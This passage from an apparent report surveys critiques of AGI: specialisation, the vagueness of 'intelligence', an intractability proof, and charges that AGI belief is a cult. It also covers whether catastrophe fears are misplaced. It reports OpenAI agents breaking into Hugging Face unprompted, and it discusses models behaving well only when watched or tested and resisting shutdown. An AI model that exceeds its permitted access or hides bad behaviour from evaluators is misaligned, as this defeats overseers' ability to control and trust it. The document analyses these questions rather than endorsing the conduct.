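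The paper's chess example has a similar problem. Goldfeder and colleagues note that even easily written programs beat Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player in history, and conclude that people are bad at chess and Carlsen is merely less bad. This is a good reason not to treat human performance as the ceiling. But a person can be a generalist without being the best at anything, as many of LeCun's critics point out. Carlsen can also drive, cook and learn a language, which a chess program cannot do.

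Goldfeder and colleagues have a more practical argument for specialisation. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, which they cite, no learning algorithm outperforms the others when performance is averaged over all possible problems, so an algorithm must suit the problems it will meet to do well. Training one system on unrelated tasks can also make it worse at each of them, an effect called negative transfer. Their example of success is AlphaFold, which transformed the prediction of protein structures by concentrating on that alone. They do not expect the same AI to do household tasks such as folding laundry.

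That prediction is testable, but they weaken it by allowing that a single system might match the specialists if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself, as some large language models already do. If a general system may be a collection of specialists, then the disagreement with Hassabis is mostly about engineering. The No Free Lunch theorem does not settle this disagreement, because the problems people care about are a tiny share of all possible problems, and the theorem does not establish how much of that share one system can cover.

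Their proposed replacement for AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", keeps most of the ambition. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, but they do not specify which tasks count as useful. They answer the objection that they are only quarrelling about a word by saying that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that mistaking humans for general thinkers has led people to try to imitate them. This is a fair criticism of definitions based on human psychology, but anyone who finds AGI alarming would find the replacement at least as alarming.

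The quarrel between Hassabis and LeCun did not begin with a disagreement about current AI. At Davos in January 2026, both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Their views have since diverged. Hassabis now says humanity is in the foothills of the singularity, while LeCun suggests that language models are not intelligent at all, because real intelligence is demonstrated by solving new problems without prior training, as The Decoder reported.

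### What AI researchers mean by intelligence

Melanie Mitchell's criticism concerns the word "intelligence". In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) contrasts how many AI researchers think about intelligence with how people who study humans and animals think about it. AI researchers, she writes, often picture a single agent that pursues a goal or maximises a reward. It is natural to suppose that such an agent could have more or less of this ability, that it could use the ability to improve its own software and quickly become vastly more intelligent, and that it might then pursue a badly chosen goal to the point of disaster.

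Most cognitive scientists would reject the starting point, because they see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities, most of them suited to a particular way of life, and not as a quantity that can simply be increased. Many also doubt that thinking can be separated from having a body, emotions and a culture. People get much of what they want by understanding and learning from others, and their goals come partly from the society around them. Mitchell infers that a machine with human-level intelligence would probably not have easy access to its own "software", just as people cannot easily re-engineer their own brains.

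Bowen Xu, a doctoral student working on AGI at Temple University, translated the essay into Chinese and published a reply to Mitchell alongside it. Xu writes that researchers chose the word "general" to distinguish their work from systems built for one domain, and that most of them would agree AGI is not superintelligence. Many of their systems are designed to learn several goals from experience, and these goals can conflict, so the systems don't fit the picture of a machine pursuing only one goal at all costs. Xu also argues that a system's body may well shape what it learns, but its learning mechanism can still be general, and that any theory covering humans, animals and machines has to leave out some biological detail on purpose.

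Cognitive science may not give us grounds to overrule AI research on this question. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that we lack a well-developed theory of how human learning works, and asks what deep learning would teach us about human learning if it proved to be a useful model. AI could then change the science that Mitchell uses to criticise it.

Events since 2024 have been mixed for her argument. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so AI has far better access to the software that produces it than people have to their brains, though improving that code is still not the same as directly changing a finished model to make it smarter. Her historical warning holds up better. Experts once thought a machine would need general intelligence to win at chess, translate or hold a conversation, and they were wrong each time. Someone who takes this year's mathematical proofs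 as a sign that AI will soon be able to do everything else may be making the same mistake.

Her essay shows that "intelligence" has no agreed scientific meaning, and that we should therefore distrust any argument that treats it as a single quantity. This is a problem for confident claims about machines millions of times more intelligent than people. It matters less for a goal defined by a list of tasks, because we can check whether a machine does the tasks without a theory of intelligence.

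### The claim that learning a human-like mind is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer what looks like the most decisive objection, a mathematical proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a human-like program exists in principle. But they argue that finding it by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the complexity of the problem that no realistic computer could supply them.

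They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and the ways humans behave in them. She must use these samples to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a roughly human way. The conditions are generous, since her data contain no errors or bias, she may use any learning method that exists or ever will, and a suitable program is certain to exist.

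The standard for success is also very low. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set that a human might show in situation s, her program must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, for example, guessing works 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but not faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia does not even have to succeed every time, as long as her own chance of success stays above a similar limit.

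The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of data in which each input comes with a yes-or-no label, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that deciding which of the two is true is intractable.

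Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could give it the labelled data as though they were human behaviour, test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat the process often enough to rule out bad luck. Whether the best program beat guessing would show whether the labels were predictable. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara showed to be impossible, so Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that impressive AI models are "decoys".

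In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof mistakenly switches from one kind of data to another. Ingenia needed a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof assumes that the method will also work on any data that a computer can efficiently generate. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on other data, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure that the method can use (a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, for instance).

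Something is wrong with the proof, because its mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for photographs". It would then show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, though computers have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

van Rooij and colleagues say that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they made everything easy for Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that they made it harder in the one respect that matters, by requiring her method to work on data that may have nothing to do with people. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, and would have to show that no learning method has built-in assumptions that happen to suit it. Guerzhoy does not claim that such a proof is impossible, or that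 AGI is feasible.

The criticism is right. The theorem shows that no method can efficiently learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it leaves open whether some method can learn to behave like a human. LeCun's appeal to the vast space of possible problems makes a similar mistake by also counting problems that never arise in the world.

Even if the argument were successfully repaired, it would not apply to most definitions of AGI. A machine can outperform people at a task without doing it as they do, much as an aeroplane flies faster than a bird, and it may be easier to build a machine that gets the right answer than one that makes human mistakes.

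### Whether a vague goal can still be useful

People who defend AGI as a goal often say that many useful concepts are vague. Medicine, for example, makes progress without an exact definition of health. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in Nature in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they judge the intelligence of machines much as we judge that of other people, using increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, from adequate conversation to gold-medal performance at olympiads, rather than one decisive test. They do not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking.

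The comparison with health rebuts the argument that AGI is meaningless because it has no sharp boundary, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not make that argument. They accept that privacy and fairness are also contested concepts, and think that arguing about them can be useful because it exposes conflicts over values. They object that people use "AGI" as though it were uncontested.

AGI also differs from health in two ways. First, medical researchers rarely aim at health as such. They try to lower blood pressure or cure tuberculosis, and can tell whether they have succeeded without agreeing on what health is. Second, people agree about the clear cases of health and illness, for example that a patient with untreated pneumonia is not well. With AGI, they agree that a pocket calculator falls short and that a machine that met every definition would qualify, but they disagree about Claude and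 GPT-6 Astra, the systems the argument is about.

A vague goal can guide research well enough. People pursue health without anyone having to declare that it has been achieved, and researchers can likewise work towards AI that does more kinds of things, and does them better, and partly measure their progress. The vagueness becomes a problem when money, contracts or laws depend on whether somebody has achieved AGI. The concept is coherent enough to guide research, but too vague for anyone to declare that AGI has been achieved without saying which definition they mean. Better definitions will not settle whether this is a good direction for research.

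### The danger without the word

Someone who accepts every criticism so far can still argue that AI is dangerous, by naming particular abilities instead of "AGI". Suppose developers build systems that can do most AI research unaided, break into well-defended computers and carry out plans lasting months. If the earlier premises about mistaken goals, power-seeking, weak monitoring and competition also hold, such systems could cause severe and irreversible damage.

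This version does what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend by replacing the term "AGI" with specific claims that people can test separately. Evaluators already measure how well models find security flaws and how long they can work alone, and Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research does not depend on whether anyone calls the model AGI.

It also holds if the other objections are right. If LeCun is right that the best AI will be specialised, a system that specialises in designing viruses could still help someone start a pandemic. The superhuman adaptable intelligence of Goldfeder and colleagues could, by definition, learn every skill on the list. If van Rooij and colleagues are right that machines will never think as we do, that is not reassuring, because a mind unlike ours would be harder to predict.

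The restatement does not fix every claim about AGI and danger. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 conveys little until the forecaster explains which abilities they mean, and one cannot average such forecasts if each person had a different machine in mind. The same goes for any estimate of doom that is conditional on AGI. Restating the argument also adds no evidence that its premises are true. The capabilities may still take decades to arrive, or developers may learn to control them.

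The vagueness can also return. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) objects that predictions of an AI apocalypse rest on intuitions about "intelligence", which has no technical definition, and recommends computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are, as a firmer basis for judging what AI can do. Adams has a point about the most extreme scenarios. It is fairly easy to say what an AI would have to do to shut down a power grid, but much harder to list what it would need to defeat every attempt to stop it, because that depends on how people respond.

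To take control from humanity permanently, an AI would need to cope with opposition and setbacks that its developers never tested it on. That takes breadth as well as skill, and breadth is roughly what people meant by "general". It comes in degrees, and tests such as ARC-AGI-3 measure some of it by giving models unfamiliar tasks. But nobody knows how much breadth a takeover would require. The restated argument is therefore more precise about an attack on a power grid or an engineered pandemic than about the loss of human control, the outcome that worries many people most.

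## The charge that AGI is a cult, a religion or a conspiracy theory

Some critics are more interested in why people believe in AGI than in what it means. They compare the belief to a religion, a cult or a conspiracy theory. Writers such as Will Douglas Heaven and Émile Torres direct the comparison at the people building AGI, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen directs it at people who fear that AI will kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky comes up in both versions. He is a self-taught theorist whose early writing inspired many AI developers, and he now wants AI research paused indefinitely.

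The three comparisons have slightly different meanings. People who call a belief religious usually mean that it promises salvation or doom. A cult is a closed group with a strong hold over its members. Believers in a conspiracy theory explain away whatever counts against it.

### Against the people who build AGI

*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an essay in MIT Technology Review, calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Heaven writes that other parallels with conspiracy thinking become obvious once one sees this. But a conspiracy theory normally alleges a secret plot, and OpenAI says openly that its first priority is to build an automated AI researcher, so the comparison can only be about how people hold the belief. Most definitions of AGI also require much less than a machine that can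 do everything.

Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru give a history of the belief in a 2024 paper, which uses the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities, extropians and cosmists want posthuman minds to spread through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalists, a community that Yudkowsky founded, try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

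According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a longer summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, begins with Francis Galton and his followers, who wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and the other movements in the bundle have close ties to it. In the 1990s, genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation, which Gebru and Torres call the second wave of eugenics. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have since put tens of billions of dollars into the movements, and Gebru and Torres argue that this drove much of the funding for AGI.

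Gebru and Torres see a likeness to religion in believers' expectation that AGI will bring either paradise or apocalypse. Believers think that AGI will solve all our problems if it has the right values, and that the default outcome is doom if it does not. Gebru and Torres also say that the prejudices of the early eugenicists persist in these circles, for example in a preoccupation with IQ. They accept that many people who work on AGI do not share these worldviews.

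Ozy Brennan's reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the acronym helps outsiders notice Silicon Valley's shared assumptions. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything, yet both think that human minds are not unique and that AI will greatly shape the future. But Brennan argues that shared assumptions don't amount to a single ideology, since Republicans and Democrats both believe in the right to vote and to criticise the government. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to colonise space. Brennan adds that atheists have long found meaning in trying to improve this world, and sees nothing sinister in that.

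Gebru and Torres have good evidence that the same people and donors turn up in several of the movements they bundle together, but Brennan is right that this does not show that the movements share a creed. Gebru and Torres also concede that many AGI developers do not hold these movements' views, so it is hard to say how much those views explain the race to build AGI.

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, is more concerned with what belief in AGI lets people do. *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Its main example is former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who argued that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change. By this reasoning, we should build more data centres and let AGI find the solution. AI Now objects that this hides what solving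 the problem would take, including political will and help for people who lose their homes. People who promoted earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how they would work.

The objection has weakened for mathematics and software, where AI companies can now point to finished work. It still applies to climate change, because a mathematical proof does not persuade governments to cooperate. AI Now also warns that belief in AGI leads people to treat technologists as experts on everything. In one of its examples, researchers announced in Nature that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, and two materials chemists then criticised the paper for overlooking systematic errors.

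O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes nearly all of these comparisons. He calls AI executives prophets who claim terrible knowledge and present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. He says the rationalists' writings about superintelligence read "like medieval theology", intricate but remote from real AI systems, though he grants that they clarified some questions about control and long-term risk. He also says the predicted date of AGI keeps moving, always close enough to justify investment but too far off for anyone to hold the forecasters to account.

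He also argues that the prophecy is self-fulfilling, because it draws money and talented researchers to AGI and away from other approaches. This is a serious criticism of how societies choose technologies, but it fits poorly with the comparison to religion. If belief in AGI attracts the money that gets AGI built, the believers' forecast was correct, whether or not building it was wise.

The charge grew louder in 2026. In The Washington Post, *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) compared the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to the feuds of "splinter sects". *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) described an "AI cult" whose members expect to upload their minds, merge with AGI and replace the human species. It described AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". Some people in the industry do hope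 for something like this. But none of the main definitions of AGI requires sentience or omnipotence, and a person can expect AI to do most office work without expecting to upload their mind.

### Against the people who fear AGI

Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He borrows an idea from economists about Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers got rich from the ban. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone, and his bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation kept out competitors.

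Andreessen gives three reasons to distrust even the Baptists: some of AI's inventors dwell on its dangers to make their own work seem more important, professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and fear of AI has become a cult. He compares it to the many other cults California has produced, including the Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate, both of which ended in mass deaths. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* quotes him as saying the group has attracted industry experts and wealthy donors and has "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs".

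He argues that the group is dangerous because some of its members call for measures as extreme as air strikes on data centres. Yudkowsky does support an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that violate it. Brennan points out that governments have weighed the risk of war against other dangers in this way since 1945. The proposal may be reckless, but it asks states to enforce a law, which is very different from a sect turning violent.

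Andreessen accepts that attacking people's motives is not enough. He also argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that because it is not alive, it has no goals and will no more decide to kill us than a toaster will. But instrumental convergence requires only that a system choose actions that further some objective. A chess program does this when it reliably takes its opponent's queen, and it is not alive either. The claim that people control AI also looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to.

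The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI differently depending on his argument. Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, but says AI is only a computer program when he dismisses its dangers.

By October 2025, the comparison with religion had led to a policy proposal. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) argues that people with apocalyptic beliefs about AI have too much influence over politicians and academics, and recommends treating them "like religious groups weighing in on the public sphere". The believers it describes hope that superintelligence will end death and also fear that an evil AGI will end humanity, so the proposal covers many of AGI's enthusiasts as well as people who fear it.

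### How much of the likeness is real

Religious patterns are easy to find in talk about AGI. The Social Science Research Council has published a comparison of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts with books by the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, which describe a technological paradise following a time of upheaval. In *Conjuring the End* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz finds the same story of destruction and rebirth in the statements of some of the most vocal members of the technology elite. But most of the features said to make AGI a cult are also found in groups that nobody would call cults.

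| Alleged likeness | Evidence for it | Who else it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Promised salvation or doom | Kurzweil and Moravec's paradise after upheaval; Yudkowsky's warnings of extinction | Early nuclear scientists, some of whom hoped for limitless energy and feared annihilation |
| Dates that move | Forecasts of human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, according to O'Sullivan | Researchers working on fusion power |
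| Insiders with special knowledge | AI companies keep their strongest models and much of their evidence private | Any industry with trade secrets |
| A closed community | The same people and donors appear in several TESCREAL movements | Many small academic fields |
| Money and power that depend on belief | AGI is a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors, according to Maréchal | Drug companies with an unproven treatment |

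The defining feature of a cult is control over its members, and there is little evidence of that here. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. The chants are odd for a research laboratory, but ordinary for a company trying to keep up morale. People also leave and criticise their former colleagues in public, as Torres did. Torres has received death threats for speaking out, but Brennan says that no thinker, major or minor, in these movements supports harassment.

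The religious comparison fits some individuals better. As a teenager, Yudkowsky called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life", which is hard to read as an engineering goal. But he is not simply defending a dogma, because he later decided that building superintelligence would probably be a disaster.

Critics of the companies building AI also disagree about whether AI executives believe what they say. Maréchal thinks they do, and that this makes them dangerous. O'Sullivan thinks superintelligence is mainly a story that helps companies profit, and cites what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees who had joined a company that talked of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he returned, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board gave way. If O'Sullivan is right that money decided the outcome, OpenAI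 behaved like an ordinary company under pressure from its biggest investor, and the comparison with a sect explains very little.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every step from Galton to OpenAI, it does not follow that AGI is impossible or that AI is safe. Judging a claim true or false by its origin is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Galton, for example, developed the statistical method of regression while studying heredity, and his follower Karl Pearson, also a eugenicist, did much to develop the modern measure of correlation. Their statistics work despite their repugnant aims, and researchers now use them to detect racial bias in AI.

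An idea's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it reminded them of Genesis. The resemblance was real but had no bearing on whether he was right. The best evidence for his idea came in 1965, when radio astronomers announced that they had detected faint radiation left over from the hot early universe.

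Some people make these comparisons without committing the fallacy. *Artificial Religion* (Coeckelbergh 2026) uses Western religious culture to explain why people think they need intelligent machines, a question that is interesting whether or not such machines are possible. Adam Becker's book about Silicon Valley's visions of the future, reviewed in Lawfare, describes where the visions came from but also argues that they ignore physical limits. Only the argument about physical limits could show that the visions are wrong. Gebru and Torres likewise argue that engineers cannot design adequate safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, and this argument does not depend on the history of eugenics.

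The origin of a belief does matter when the belief is itself the evidence. Most people cannot inspect an unreleased AI model, so they have to rely on what insiders tell them. Bayes' rule says how far a statement should move a listener:

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that superhuman AI is a few years away, and an executive who is raising money says that it is. If the executive would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5, and the listener's estimate should rise to about 27%. If a researcher with nothing to gain would say it with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false, hearing it from the researcher instead should raise the odds tenfold and the estimate to about 71%. These numbers are invented,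 but they show how a conflict of interest can make a statement nearly useless as evidence without making it false.

Group pressure has a similar effect. Ten researchers who reached the same conclusion separately are much stronger evidence than ten who heard it from the same friend, because the second ten are really repeating one opinion. A long list of signatures from people who work together and read the same blogs is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But testimony is only part of the case for taking AI seriously. Some people who cite METR's measurements of what models can do also hope to live forever, but that doesn't make the measurements less accurate.

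### Whether the claims can be shown false

Andreessen's best challenge to people who fear AI is to ask what would falsify their hypothesis. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. "AGI will exist one day" fails this test, because it sets no date by which its supporters would have to admit they were wrong. "AGI is impossible" does better, since one example would refute it, but only if the people who say it specify in advance what would count as AGI.

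Many claims about AGI are more precise than these. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively within five years. That prediction has a deadline but no agreed measure. Extrapolating METR's time-horizon trend gives a prediction with both, and it will have failed if horizons are still near 30 hours in late 2027.

A prediction of human extinction is harder to test, because nobody would be left to record that it came true. Researchers can still test its premises, such as whether models get around people's instructions and whether monitors catch them. Andreessen also asked how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone, and complained in 2023 that the question mostly went unanswered. Developers have since published warning thresholds, and Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for dramatically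 accelerated AI research. This is an answer to his question, although Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decided when it had been met.

The risk of conspiracy thinking is most serious when people interpret safety tests. Misbehaviour in a test looks like evidence that a model has bad values, but a worried observer may dismiss good behaviour by saying that the model recognised the test and hid those values. Models do sometimes suspect that they are being tested, so the worry is reasonable. But if bad behaviour raises the probability that a model has bad values, good behaviour must lower it at least a little.

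Good behaviour in a test lowers the probability that a model has bad values by an amount that depends on the test. If that probability starts at 30%, and bad models misbehave in the test 40% of the time and good ones 5%, misbehaviour raises it to 77% and good behaviour lowers it to 21%. If bad models are so good at spotting the test that they misbehave only 6% of the time, misbehaviour raises the probability only to 34% and good behaviour leaves it at almost 30%. An observer may then reasonably call the test uninformative, but an observer who is alarmed by every failure and unmoved by every success is no longer learning from it.

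Enthusiasts have their own way of protecting the belief. AI Now complains that they excuse the persistent faults of today's models by saying that AGI will be an entirely new kind of system without those faults, a claim that no fault in an existing model could disprove. Sceptics can protect their view too, by deciding after each new achievement that it never required intelligence. In all three cases the remedy is to say beforehand which result would change one's mind.

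### Conflicts of interest and group pressure

The charge is most useful as a warning about whom to trust. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Solnit (2026) reports in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some people thought even this was a publicity stunt, and sees their suspicion as a sign of how little the public trusts the industry. Coxon denied it and said that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press.

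Coxon's account is good evidence that the fear is sincere, and it counts against the view that Andreessen's bootleggers fully explain it. It is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic among people who thought about the same danger, and sincere people can persuade one another of something false.

Money can influence them as well. O'Sullivan notes that philanthropists close to effective altruism have paid for a good deal of AI safety research, and that the movement encourages its supporters to take jobs in government and at the major AI developers. Brennan replies that every social movement raises funds and tries to persuade influential people. That is true, but common practices can still create conflicts of interest. Drug companies routinely pay for trials of their own products, which is why medical journals require authors to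 disclose who funded them.

The same precautions would work for AI. Researchers and executives who make predictions about AGI can disclose their shares and funding, and developers can let outsiders check their results. METR's review of Anthropic was a step in this direction, though the public still has to take a good deal on trust because of the company's redactions. AI Now would go further and give nurses, for example, a say in how hospitals use AI. Critics should face the same scrutiny, beginning with Andreessen, whose fortune depends partly on technology companies that regulation might slow down.

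Group pressure is harder to disclose than financial interests, because people often do not notice it. Developers could ask their staff for anonymous estimates of the danger before they discuss it with each other, and publish the results. If Coxon is right, those estimates would be more alarming than what the same people say in interviews.

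## The view that talk of AI catastrophe is mistaken or a distraction

Some critics think the fear of AI catastrophe is itself wrong or harmful, though for very different reasons. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said that the danger was too remote to work on. Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker think that intelligent machines would have no wish to dominate anyone, and Pinker expects engineers to make them safe as they develop them. The journalist Natasha Lennard and the science writer Philip Ball think that stories about extinction serve the AI companies. President Trump called the danger a hoax.

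These objections are separate arguments. Lennard wants people to confront the harm AI companies already do, while Trump opposes robust regulation of them. LeCun could be right about machines' goals even if Ng was wrong about how soon machines will be powerful.

### Too far off to worry about

In 2015 Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The remark implies both that the danger is distant and that nobody can usefully prepare for it yet. Both claims were reasonable when the best AI systems labelled photographs and transcribed speech.

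Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His version fits 2026 better, because overcrowding on Mars is a distant problem, while OpenAI says its first priority is to build an automated AI researcher.

Even if the danger is far off, that alone does not justify waiting. If making AI safe takes 15 years, work has to start at least 15 years before the danger arrives. A sceptic who argues for waiting therefore needs to estimate both how long the safety work will take and how long it will be until the danger arrives, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

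Ng's later objections would apply even if AGI were near. Responding to the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk, he said that AI would be a key part of the solution to pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so people who want humanity to survive should want AI to go faster. This is a better argument than his earlier one, but it requires comparing the risks AI removes with those it adds. Asteroids are a poor reason to hurry, since the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. Pandemics are a stronger reason, although AI could also help someone start one. In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

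### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They argued that people want status and power because they descend from social primates that competed for them. AI has no such history, so it need not have those desires. Pinker made much the same argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that being intelligent is different from wanting something, and that people who expect AI to seize power are projecting alpha-male psychology onto a machine.

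This is a good reply to films about resentful robots, but not to the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume that an AI wants power for its own sake. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

In an online debate in 2019, LeCun replied to Russell that a robot would have no reason to resist being switched off once it had delivered the coffee, and that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. The two therefore agree that a badly specified objective would be dangerous in a powerful machine. They disagree about how easily developers can avoid one, which is a question about engineering rather than the nature of intelligence.

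More recently, *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argues that the idea is defined too loosely to make clear predictions, and that on the most charitable reading it has been a poor guide to how AI behaves. Arepo, who does not claim to be an expert, also applies this criticism to the Hugging Face attack. The attack fits the theory badly in one respect, since METR found that the agents seemed mainly curious about how the test was scored, and nobody has shown that they were trying to keep themselves running. But they did break into computers as a means to something else, which is the kind of behaviour the theory describes. A loose theory that gets some cases right is a reason to study what models do, but it doesn't justify confidence that they will or won't seek power.

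### Whether engineers will build in safety as they go

Pinker also argued in *Enlightenment Now* that developers will build AI in steps, as they build any other technology, testing it before release and adjusting it afterwards. He quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers do not talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. Russell, who takes the danger seriously, was describing how AI research ought to work.

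In the best-known disaster story, someone asks a superintelligent AI to make paperclips and it converts everything, including people, into paperclips. Pinker thought this story contradicted itself, because a machine brilliant enough to overpower humanity would not be so stupid as to misunderstand the request. He was partly right, since language models usually interpret vague instructions sensibly. But a model can understand what people want without having learned to act on it, and that is the problem that now worries most safety researchers.

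The comparison with bridges also makes AI safety look more rigorous than it is. An engineer can calculate the load on a beam and make the beam several times stronger than necessary, but AI developers have no such calculation and must rely on tests. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

Aviation is a better comparison for Pinker's argument. Airliners became very safe because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the faults they found. AI developers are learning in a similar way. OpenAI paused some of its work after the July incident, and Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra much better aligned than its predecessor. This method works as long as the early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones. It would fail if a model behaved well while it was weak or being watched, and badly once people could no longer correct it.

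The reliability required of each system also rises with the number of powerful systems. If each has a 99% chance of being safe and failures are independent, the chance that the first 100 are all safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%. One failure need not be a disaster, because people and other AI systems might contain it. Pinker's argument is therefore stronger if power stays spread among many systems than if one gets far ahead.

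### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026 Pinker defended these views against Scott Alexander, the blogger whose definition of AGI and estimates of doom appear earlier in this report. On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime". He also accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male and that nobody should trust them because they lead "unconventional lifestyles".

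Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published in Quillette, he compared the challenge to a duel and said he would "delope", or fire into the ground. He thought a formal debate with an audience vote would reduce a complicated subject to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that the vote would depend on who bought tickets. If they were going to bet, he would rather bet on checkable predictions. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever insulting him. But he stood by his opinion that most of the doom scenarios, including the one about paperclips, are preposterous.

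Pinker first argued in his letter that people who predict doom have "an underdeveloped conception of intelligence", treating it as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments.

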